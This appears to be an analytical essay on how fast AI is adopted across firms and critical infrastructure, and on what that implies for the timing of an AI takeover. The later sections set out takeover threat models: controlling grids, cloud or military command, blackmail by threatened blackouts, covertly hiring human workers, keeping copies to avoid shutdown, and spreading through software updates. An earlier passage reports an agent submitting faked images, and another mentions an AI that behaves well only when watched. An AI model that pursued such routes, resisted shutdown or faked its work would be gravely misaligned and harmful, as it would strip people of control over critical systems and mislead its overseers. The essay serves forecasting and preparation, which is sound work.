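The study is out of date because it priced a system that engineers had to train for each task. A general model that accepts images spreads most of its development cost over all its customers. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. If each check used 2,000 input tokens for a photograph of flour or eggs and its instructions, and 100 output tokens for the answer, 10,000 checks would cost about $200. The bakery could easily afford that, but somebody would still have to take the photographs. The time saved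 would be about a third of one baker's job, spread over five people, so the owner could not cut a job unless the bakers reorganised their work.

The concern about data has proved more justified than the one about slowing progress. One firm that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No general model could have learned to recognize those parts from public data. The firm might now be able to show a general model its catalogue with each request instead of training a new model, but it would still have to photograph the parts and agree to share the pictures.

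Several of the same researchers have since argued that people will keep part of the work even in the long run. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can automate part of a task rather than all or none of it. It estimates that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The method is different, so the fall from 23% is not a trend. Accuracy gets very expensive near perfection. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as much training data. A firm should therefore stop improving the AI at some point and leave the hard cases to people.

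This argument is convincing for a firm that pays to make its own system more accurate. But when the developer of a shared model pays, each customer gets the improvement at almost no extra cost. Li and colleagues themselves find that if all firms shared a system, those that adopted it would typically automate the large majority of the task.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing test of how much complete work AI can do. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already finished. The projects include product animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

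In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The score then rose quickly, partly because of how the testers ran the agents. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results published in July, describes a new set-up in which one agent did the work and a second, playing a demanding client, opened the files and sent them back with complaints. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

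| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a professional standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Tawil |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 新智元 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Higher success rates also make AI cheaper to use. If an agent spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded 16.1% of the time, each acceptable result would cost about $930, more than the $633 the professionals charged on average. At a 41.3% success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $360. A client would also have to pay somebody to check which results were acceptable.

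The projects leave out much of what makes integration hard. Mazeika and colleagues excluded open-ended jobs and work that requires talking to the client, belonging to a team or using the client's live systems. They also made sure each brief contained everything a freelancer needed. These are sensible rules for a fair test, but a new employee spends the first few months learning things that aren't in any brief. An agent could do very well on the index and still make a poor employee, which may be why Fable 5.2 fell short at Epoch. The index also understates what AI can do in one respect, because Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs on the grounds that AI could already do many of them.

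If better AI were already removing the barriers to its own adoption, adoption should have sped up. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold, while the share of American firms using AI went from about 17% to 25%. The number of new adopters does not yet show a speed-up, though firms may need a year or two to respond to better models, and existing users may have expanded their use.

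### When it pays to stop checking

Having to check a model's work limits how much a firm can save by using it. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may have to check all of its work to find the 1% that is wrong.

AI cannot yet reliably replace these checkers. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the index, tried using AI judges in place of human evaluators, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

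Infante, in *When will AI transform the economy?*, uses an imaginary translation firm to show what happens as AI becomes more reliable. A translator who earns $60 an hour takes 300 hours over a book of 5,000 sentences, which costs the firm $18,000. Reviewing a machine translation takes 100 hours, and each wrong sentence that gets into print costs the firm $50 in lost business. The machine itself costs almost nothing. If we assume that correcting a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch, the costs per book are:

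| Sentences the machine gets right | Cost if a person checks and corrects | Cost if nobody checks | Human hours under the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 97% saves the firm 21 hours of work on each book. Raising it from 97% to 99% saves all the remaining 109, because checking then costs more than the mistakes it prevents and the firm stops doing it. Someone extrapolating from the first saving would not have expected the second to be so large.

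The switch comes later where mistakes cost more. If each wrong sentence cost $500, the firm would keep its checkers until the machine got about 99.8% of sentences right. Infante adds that real tasks vary in difficulty, so a whole industry would switch less abruptly.

Li and colleagues expect people to keep the hard cases, while Infante expects them to lose the job suddenly. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI keeps getting more accurate at no extra cost to the firm that uses it. Infante assumes that it does, which seems closer to the truth for a firm that rents a general model. But Infante also assumes that the error rate stays the same after people stop checking, which would be false of an AI system that behaved well only while people were watching.

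### The slowest part of the work

Suppose AI speeds up part of a process and leaves the rest alone. If s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes, then the whole process goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI can do nine months of a ten-month project ten times as fast (s = 0.9, k = 10), those nine months shrink to 0.9 and the remaining month is unchanged. The project then takes 1.9 months, which is 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take a month, so no value of k can make it more than ten times faster.

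| Share of the work that AI speeds up (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | Instant (no limit on k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The result changes a great deal if AI also takes over the bottleneck tasks. With s at 0.9, making AI ten times faster again raises the total only from 5.3 to 9.2. With s at 0.99, the same improvement raises it from 9.2 to 50. Once AI can do everything, the total rises in proportion to AI's speed. People who expect slow change tend to assume that AI will remain unable to do some share of the work, while people who expect fast change assume that this share will shrink to zero.

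The formula treats the remaining work as fixed, which it may not be. A firm can sometimes drop a slow step, such as an unnecessary committee meeting, or do it at the same time as other steps. A slow step can also get slower. If AI helped companies file ten times as many applications with a regulator whose staff hadn't grown, an approval that used to take a month could take most of a year.

### What self-driving cars needed from the road

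Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of AI that could improve only through long experience in the real world. According to Infante, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, could complete demonstration routes in 2010 but needed about another fifteen years to remove the human safety monitor. For most of that time, better software improved the car as a driving aid but did not save the cost of a driver. Once the monitor was gone, Waymo could run a fleet all day with very little labour.

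Some problems with self-driving cars appeared only in use. Second Thoughts describes how Waymo's cars once crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying the neighbours. Engineers could have simulated this in advance only if they had thought of it. Waymo also had to do separate work for new driving conditions, and well into 2025 it still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow.

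The cars still needed some human oversight after the safety monitor left. One reader of Infante's essay replied that staff watched the cars remotely, and recalled that at Cruise, another robotaxi company, each person had monitored 15 to 20 cars in 2023. At that ratio, a company needs about 95% less human attention per car than it does with a person in every one.

The limits of AI at the time may explain part of the delay in self-driving cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so the task does not require millions of miles of practice. Tawil quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, as saying that AI systems "generalize dramatically worse than people". A system that learned as efficiently as a person might need far less time on the road.

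But other people would still want evidence that it was safe, and more intelligence does not supply that evidence by itself. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to travel about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before we could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. (At the human rate, the chance of getting that far without a fatal crash is e⁻³, or about 5%.) A thousand cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take six years. Ten thousand would take about seven months, but an authority would have to allow that many onto the road before it had the evidence.

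Many office jobs are easier to test than driving. A firm can give AI last year's invoices and compare its decisions with the clerks', without risking any money. Running an electricity grid may be more like driving. A country has only one grid or a few, so it can't gather experience quickly by running thousands at once. By the same reasoning, an operator that wanted 95% confidence that AI would cause a major blackout less than once in twenty years would need sixty years of operation on a single grid. Simulations and trials alongside human controllers would shorten this a lot, though the operator would have to trust that these tests covered the failures that mattered. An operator under pressure might also accept much weaker evidence.

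### Which barriers are likely to fall

AI could do the work needed to remove some barriers to its adoption, and it could make the work of removing others cheaper. The rest remain until a person or an institution agrees to lift them.

| Barrier | What more capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Old software and scattered data | Do most of the work | Access to the systems, and tests before the switch |
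| Written procedures | Learn them | Keeping them up to date |
| Training staff | Make it cheaper | The time people need to learn |
| Unwritten know-how | Make it cheaper to collect, by interviewing staff | The staff's willingness to share it |
| Checking AI's work | Make it cheaper | Errors that AI checkers miss |
| Liability | Help to estimate the risk | An insurer or a court that accepts it |
| Professional licensing | Help to prepare the case | A change in the rules |
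| Consent of workers and customers | Argue for it | Their agreement |

The software barrier looks likely to fall first. Programming is one of current models' strongest skills, and a firm can often test new software alongside the old before relying on it. AI developers are also working on the difficulties their customers face. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) observes that a more intelligent model is no longer enough for a successful release. Along with Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced new safeguards for businesses and a 75% cut in the price of reusing information the model had already processed, which makes long-running agents cheaper.

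Training and know-how will probably get cheaper more slowly, because they depend on people's time and goodwill. Workers who expect AI to replace them have even less reason to help than the cutters at Sialkot's football makers had, and may not explain their jobs to it carefully. A firm could record how they work instead, but it might need their consent or have to change their contracts.

The need for permission could last a long time, but it could also disappear quickly. A legislature that feared falling behind another country could change a licensing law within months, whereas factory owners had to wait decades for old plants to wear out. Liability could also come to favour AI. Companies now have good reason to fear having to pay for a costly mistake by their AI. But if insurers found that AI made fewer mistakes than people, they might charge higher premiums to companies that kept people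 in control.

Users who only want advice can also use AI without permission, as many doctors already do. To approve loans by itself, an AI system would need permission from someone with the authority to give it, or it would have to act without permission and avoid being stopped.

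## Which functions an AI would have to control, and whether it could do without human workers

An AI system could approve every loan and answer every customer's email in the United States without controlling the electricity supply. A small number of organisations run the functions that everyone else depends on. The country has roughly six million firms with employees. If a hundred of them ran all its privately owned critical functions and all hundred handed control to AI, the share of firms using AI would rise by less than 0.002 percentage points.

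### How six critical functions differ

| Function in the United States | Who runs it | Shared suppliers | Regulation | Fallback without the computers | What AI and other software do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Thousands of utilities, about sixty regional control rooms | A few makers of control software | Mandatory reliability standards | Crews can work some equipment by hand | Forecast demand, wind and sunshine |
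| Payments | Thousands of banks, a few networks that settle between them | Processing and cloud companies | Close supervision of banks | Cash, for small purchases | Detect fraud |
| Financial trading | Thousands of firms, a few dozen trading venues | Clearing houses and data feeds | Automatic halts and limits on risk | Stop trading | Place most orders |
| Air traffic control | One federal agency | A few large contractors | The same agency sets the rules | Fewer flights, further apart | Suggest routes and schedules |
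| Cloud computing | Three dominant companies | Makers of chips and security software | Light | Few customers can move quickly | Manage servers, write code |
| Military command | One chain of command | A few large contractors | Military law and policy | Officers train to work without communications | Analyse intelligence, suggest targets |

An AI system would need to control only the organizations whose decisions bind everyone else, so the total number of operators can overstate the task. Thousands of utilities sell electricity, but about sixty control rooms keep supply equal to demand, and the largest cover much of the population. Thousands of banks similarly rely on a few networks to settle what they owe one another.

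Having so few operators can speed up adoption or hold it back. A single decision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could put AI into every American air traffic control centre or keep it out of all of them.

The functions also depend on one another. Data centres need electricity, payment networks need data centres, and power companies need to pay for fuel. An AI system that controlled only the cloud could stop a customer from deleting it, but it couldn't stop a grid operator from cutting its power. Backup generators might keep it running for days, but then somebody would have to deliver more fuel. To keep control, an AI would therefore probably need to control several functions at once, or have the cooperation of the people who run the others.

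Military command may be an exception, because force can make up for a lack of control elsewhere. An army that obeyed an AI system could occupy a power station and make the engineers run it.

### Trading and air traffic control

Machines took over executing stock trades within a few years. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a small order on the New York Stock Exchange took about ten seconds to go through in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79% to 25% as electronic rivals took its business.

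Trading was unusually easy to automate. An order is just a message, so nobody had to rebuild machinery. A firm could automate its own orders without asking anyone else to change, and it bore most of the cost if its software went wrong. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, but the rest of the market opened as usual the next day. Regulators also helped with a 2005 rule that required brokers to respect an exchange's best price only if the exchange could execute orders at that price automatically.

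Exchanges also have a simple fallback because they can stop trading. The New York Stock Exchange closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Programs place most of the orders, but people still decide who may trade, what the programs may risk and when the market closes. Machines can therefore do nearly all the work of a function without effectively controlling it.

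Air traffic control has changed far more slowly. The FAA has been trying to modernise its systems since the 1980s, with limited results, according to *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Controllers handle up to 45,000 flights a day. The FAA has judged 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, partly because it is running out of spare parts and people who understand the old technology. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) found that some replacements were still 10 to 13 years away.

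Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025 to speed this up. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced about half of its 5,170 old copper lines with optical fibre, and it plans to finish the first phase in December 2028. It has no start or finish date for the second phase, which includes new automation systems to track aircraft. Despite the funding, GAO found that nobody had combined the 11,389 separate project schedules into one, so several projects may need the same site at once. *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that officials were considering a smaller role for Peraton, which had won a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the new systems eight months earlier.

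Yet the FAA announced the nationwide expansion of an AI tool seven weeks after launching it in one region. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes the tool, SMART, which predicts congestion from about 200 streams of data on weather, flight paths, traffic and staffing. The FAA launched SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and on 10 November announced its expansion to all 22 centres that manage aircraft between airports. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety and training. They had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, but the FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch.

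SMART could spread so quickly because it only gives advice. Specialists in Washington study its output and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them on to local managers. Those managers decide whether to follow them, and controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In its first seven weeks SMART helped reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day. Critics quoted by the broadcaster NPR doubt that it will do much for air traffic control's bigger problems (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

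Old equipment therefore keeps out some kinds of AI but not others. An AI system that directed aircraft by itself would have to work through the FAA's current tracking software, and the FAA doesn't yet know when it will replace that software. A system that advises managers needs only data and a screen. If managers came to accept its schedules without checking them, AI would be deciding which planes fly when, even though much of the equipment still dated from the last century.

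### One update, 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made their Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million devices. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Organisations with a lot to protect were the most likely to have bought the software.

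These customers may have spent months or years choosing, testing and installing CrowdStrike's product. After that, CrowdStrike could change what ran on their computers within minutes, without each update going through the same slow adoption process.

A power company that would never use AI in its control room might still be exposed to AI through its suppliers. If a computer security company let an AI system write, test and send out its updates, a survey would count one more firm using AI, but those updates would run on thousands of customers' machines. Customers can reduce this risk by installing updates on a few machines first, and operators often keep the computers that control power stations separate from the office network. These precautions take time and money, and security updates are the ones customers least want to delay.

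An update can also give someone access without breaking anything. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden code in updates to SolarWinds network software. About 18,000 customers, including US government departments, had installed the updates, and nobody noticed the code for months. An AI system might use the same method without its developer's permission. AI models are already good enough at hacking that the US government briefly restricted exports of one, as the researcher Damon Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

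### Stopping a function is easier than running it

The CrowdStrike failure stopped some work at airlines and hospitals, but it gave nobody control of them. To get that work going again, technicians had to visit many of the machines, restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

Ending a blackout also takes human work. In April 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Engineers took until the following morning to restore it fully, bringing in power from France and Morocco and restarting hydroelectric plants. Keeping the grid running afterwards would take working power stations, fuel, spare parts and line repair crews for years.

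The power to disrupt could still lead to control through blackmail. An AI system might threaten to black out a country unless the government left the system running. But a blackout would also hit the data centres the system ran on, and an open threat would give engineers a strong reason to disconnect it. Blackmail would work better for a system with copies in several countries, or one that people depended on so heavily that switching it off would do as much damage as the blackout.

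Whether an AI system could run a critical function without human help depends mostly on whether it could do the physical work. On a power grid, for example, software can open a circuit breaker but can't replace a burnt-out transformer.

### AI direction and human hands

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might come to do that work. It is a rough research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Davidson and Hadshar say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. An industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration in physical production once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and to pass through three stages.

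In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that AI could watch the job and advise on each step. AI would also plan the work of whole factories. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories can make more robots without human labor. In the third stage, very small machines build things far faster than large ones can, much as bacteria multiply faster than cattle.

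Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three guesses:

- About 2× from making the average worker as productive as the best ones. In studies of workers within a firm, the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- About 3× from running every firm as well as the top firms.
- About 2× from office workers who move into manual work when AI takes their jobs.

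The product is 12, rounded to 10. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

That looks too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they have better equipment and better workers, so the second factor includes some advantages that AI advice can't supply and some that are already in the first factor. Davidson and Hadshar correct roughly for equipment by using a less extreme group of top firms. More output also takes more materials. A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks, and the kilns, quarries and power stations that supply them can't all produce ten times as much just because their staff get better instructions. A gain of two or three times seems more plausible.

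Who makes the decisions matters more for a takeover than the size of the gain. In this stage, AI plans the work and tells people what to do, but the economy still depends entirely on their labour.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts at the second stage, when robots can do all the work of production. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Other data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. Binder uses these figures to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself if it needed no human workers.

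If every industry grows at the same rate, g, and nobody consumes anything, the output of all the industries has to satisfy:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces equipment that wears out, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain.

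As a simplified example, suppose an economy has only one industry, in which machines worth 100 produce goods worth 90 a year. Production uses up 24 of this and replacing worn-out machines takes 6, which leaves 60 for new machines. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln(2)/0.6, or about 1.2 years.

Real economies grow much more slowly because extra machines are of little use without extra people to work them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. If factories could make their own workers, the need for more people would no longer limit growth.

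Binder assumes that AI can do all production work at a reasonable cost, and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. A robot costs $30,000 in the main version of the calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts with the full results, adds complications one at a time. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
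|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline doubling time of roughly one year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests everything it produces. With a fairly ordinary amount of consumption, the doubling time is two to three years. Binder expects competition between countries to keep investment high. An AI system that had already taken control might also have little interest in what people consumed, in which case the faster figures would apply to it.

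Growth would be slower at first because today's economy produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fast-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift, using electricity production as the best single measure of progress. If the economy invests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, electricity production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

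These results depend heavily on assuming full automation. A forum user who recommended Binder's work wrote that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood", which seems right. Binder's calculation does show that the supply of steel, cement and machine tools would not limit an automated economy to today's growth rate.

### From five million robots to a billion

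The world has far fewer robots than an economy without human workers would need. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the number of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. The federation (2026) also counted 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about one for every 66.

A billion robots would be roughly enough to replace human labour. A robot that ran day and night would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so a billion of them could work as many hours as 4.4 billion people. Going from 5 million robots to a billion is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings.

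Davidson and Hadshar say the most recent doubling took six years. The federation's newer figures suggest a slightly slower pace, with the stock growing by 9% a year, which would double it in about eight years.

| Time to double | From 5 million to 50 million | From 5 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years (growth of 9% a year) | 27 years | 61 years |
| 6 years (the recent pace, according to Davidson and Hadshar) | 20 years | 46 years |
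| 2 years | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |

The time needed to build enough robots depends far more on the doubling time than on the target number. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots could at first double in number about once a year, given current physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, though in an appendix to the same note they conclude that a doubling would take "a few years". They expect the pace to increase as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each and the rest three months each, so the world would reach a billion robots in a little under five years. They warn that factories or other equipment might not get cheaper as quickly as robots do, which would slow the whole expansion.

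*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that even the first doublings might take only months, because robots would be so profitable that outside investors would pay for more of them. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that did work worth $30 an hour around the clock would earn back its price in about six weeks. But investors can't buy robots that nobody has built yet, and each robot would earn less as competition from other robots grew.

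All these calculations assume that today's 5 million robots could do a person's job. Most are factory arms that repeat one programmed movement, and they couldn't repair a power line no matter how good their software was. Far fewer robots have more general uses. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number would have to double about 16 times to reach a billion.

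### What could slow the doublings

Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, according to Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI. They don't expect this to be a good guide to future growth, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Estimates of recent shipments also differ. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a little over 22,000 for the first half of 2026, while an industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) counts more than 40,000 from China alone. Both figures are higher than the estimate for all of 2025.

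Most of these humanoid robots are still in laboratories and showrooms rather than doing useful jobs, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The warehouse company GXO has one of the larger plans to put them to work. It may use up to 1,000 over four years if trials go well, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

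Binder replies that the hardware is already good enough and that robots mainly lack intelligence. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. A robot controlled by a capable AI system might be useful even with quite simple hands. This argument is convincing for construction and factory work, but less so for repairs in cramped or unfamiliar places, where someone operating a machine remotely is often much slower than a person on the spot.

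Even if robots became fully capable overnight, companies would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière found that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. The tightest shortage would be in precision gears for the joints. If every suitable gear made today went into humanoids, manufacturers could produce about 500,000 a year, thirty times as many as in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots that build robots.

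Construction delays slow growth in Binder's model but don't stop it. If plants run day and night and new buildings stand idle for an average of two years, the economy's doubling time rises from 0.9 years to about 1.4. But these delays exclude the time before construction starts. An American power line can take ten years, and its builders may spend much of that time on permits and disputes with landowners. Electricity is already one of the slowest industries to expand in the model, so a delay there would hold back the others.

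Binder expects some state or country to relax its rules and get rich, which would force others to follow. This is plausible for robot factories, because they can be built almost anywhere. But the permissive country would still need power, ore and chips, and a small country might have to buy them from countries that had kept their rules.

Raw materials other than oil are unlikely to slow growth much. Mining is only about 1% of output, so copper mines could need two or three times as much equipment with little effect. Oil is the exception because building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries, or by nuclear plants, would double in size about every year and a half.

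Computer chips are harder to judge. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted to not having looked at them in detail. An AI system that wanted to manage without people would eventually stop working if it couldn't make or buy replacement chips, however little they cost.

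The same distinction affects a wider argument about bottleneck tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which every task is essential and even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total production finite. Binder answers that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, workers could leave the other nineteen and do that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. But the workers would first have to learn that task, which takes years if the task is maintaining the machines that make advanced chips.

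Binder's answer is about growth, but a takeover depends on whether people can still refuse to work. If an economy had grown twentyfold but still needed people for one essential task, those people would have enormous power, as a few thousand elevator operators did in New York in 1945. However, an AI system whose only goal was to survive would need only enough robots to run some power stations, data centres, mines and chip factories, not a billion robots or a larger economy. Nobody knows how many that is. If it were 50 million, the number of robots would have to double 3.3 times from today's total, instead of the 7.6 times needed to reach a billion, provided that the robots could do the work.

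### Would it need robots at all?

Every human ruler has depended on workers. A dictator can't run a power station alone, but dictators have controlled whole countries for decades because enough soldiers, officials and engineers obeyed them. An AI system might keep control in the same way, through payment, persuasion or fear, while people still did all the physical work.

Paying people would probably be the simplest way for an AI to get human workers. An AI system with access to a company's accounts could hire contractors who never met their employer. Many of them wouldn't need to know that they were working for an AI, let alone agree with its aims. Crews that repair power lines already go where a scheduling system sends them, and their work would be much the same if an AI rather than a manager decided which lines to repair first. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, such arrangements would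 be normal because employees would take instructions from AI all day.

People could still refuse to work, but for this to be effective they would have to know what was happening, agree that it should stop, and act together. An AI that controlled payments could reward those who stayed at work and cut off those who didn't. Some people might support it sincerely, perhaps because it had made them rich or they trusted it more than their government.

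An AI system would be weaker than a dictator in one respect, because it would run on computers that data-centre technicians maintain and could switch off. It would therefore need either copies in many places or loyal staff at a few data centres. Its human helpers could also change their minds, and would be more likely to as its aims became obvious.

An AI system would therefore not need robots to take over, but without them it would have a strong reason to keep human workers alive, paid and reasonably content afterwards, because its chips and electricity would depend on their work. In *AI 2027*, the AI starts killing people only after robots can run the economy without them.

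## What slow adoption does to the date of a takeover and to the time for preparation

An AI system that could pay or frighten people into working for it would not have to wait for robots, but it might still have to wait for adoption. How long this would delay a takeover depends on whether the system needs adoption by most organisations or only a few. A simple model can illustrate the difference, though its numbers are round guesses and it is not a forecast.

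### Two routes and two dates

Suppose a takeover happens, and AI capable of it arrives in year C. On the narrow route, the AI gains control through a few institutions, such as its developer and an army, which takes d years. On the wide route, control passes to AI only once most of the organisations that matter rely on it, which takes L years. The takeover happens in year C + d if the narrow route is open, and otherwise in year C + L.

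With C = 2028, d = 1 and L = 15, the dates are 2029 and 2043. This C is slightly later than when the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace the best human researchers. An L of 15 years is longer than the roughly nine years it might take for the share of American firms using AI to climb from 10% to 90%, and much shorter than the 37 years that electric motors took. If 2028 seems too early, adding ten years to C makes both dates ten years later.

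Nobody knows whether the narrow route is open, so let p be the probability that it is. Then:

average date = C + pd + (1 − p)L

Lengthening L by ten years makes the average date 10(1 − p) years later, but the earliest outcomes, a share p of the total, stay in 2029.

| | Average, L = 15 | Average, L = 25 | Median, L = 15 | Median, L = 25 | Chance of takeover before 2040, either L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
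| p = 0.3 | 2038.8 | 2045.8 | 2043 | 2053 | 30% |
| p = 0.7 | 2033.2 | 2036.2 | 2029 | 2029 | 70% |

The median moves by the full ten years when p is 0.3 but doesn't move at all when p is 0.7. Two forecasters who put p at 0.49 and 0.51 almost agree, yet their medians are fourteen years apart. The average is no better as a guide, since it can fall in 2038 or 2039, when the model has no takeovers. If forecasters were also unsure about C, d and L, each of the two dates would become a range and the median would move less abruptly, but it could still be late despite a large chance of an early takeover. The chance of a takeover before a given year is therefore more useful to somebody who has to decide when a safeguard must be ready.

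Slow adoption can lower even that chance compared with very fast adoption. With L at 5, the wide route also leads to a takeover by 2033, so the chance before 2040 is 100%. Raising L to 15 cuts the chance to p, and raising it further to 25 has no effect. For the next decade or so, the chance of a takeover depends heavily on whether AI can remove its own barriers to adoption, and very little on whether it would otherwise spread like the tractor or like the telephone exchange.

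### Failed attempts, human responses and linked dates

The model assumes that the first takeover attempt succeeds, but it might fail. People would then probably shut the system down and guard critical functions more closely. An AI system that foresaw this might wait until it had more control, even if the narrow route was open. In that case d would depend partly on how fast organisations adopted AI.

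People might also find a lasting way to keep AI under control before the takeover happens. Suppose they have a 5% chance of doing so in each year after C. The narrow route takes only a year, so 95% of takeovers by that route still happen. On the wide route, 46% still happen if L is 15 and 28% if L is 25. When L rises from 15 to 25, the total chance of a takeover falls from 61% to 48% if p is 0.3, but only from 80% to 75% if p is 0.7.

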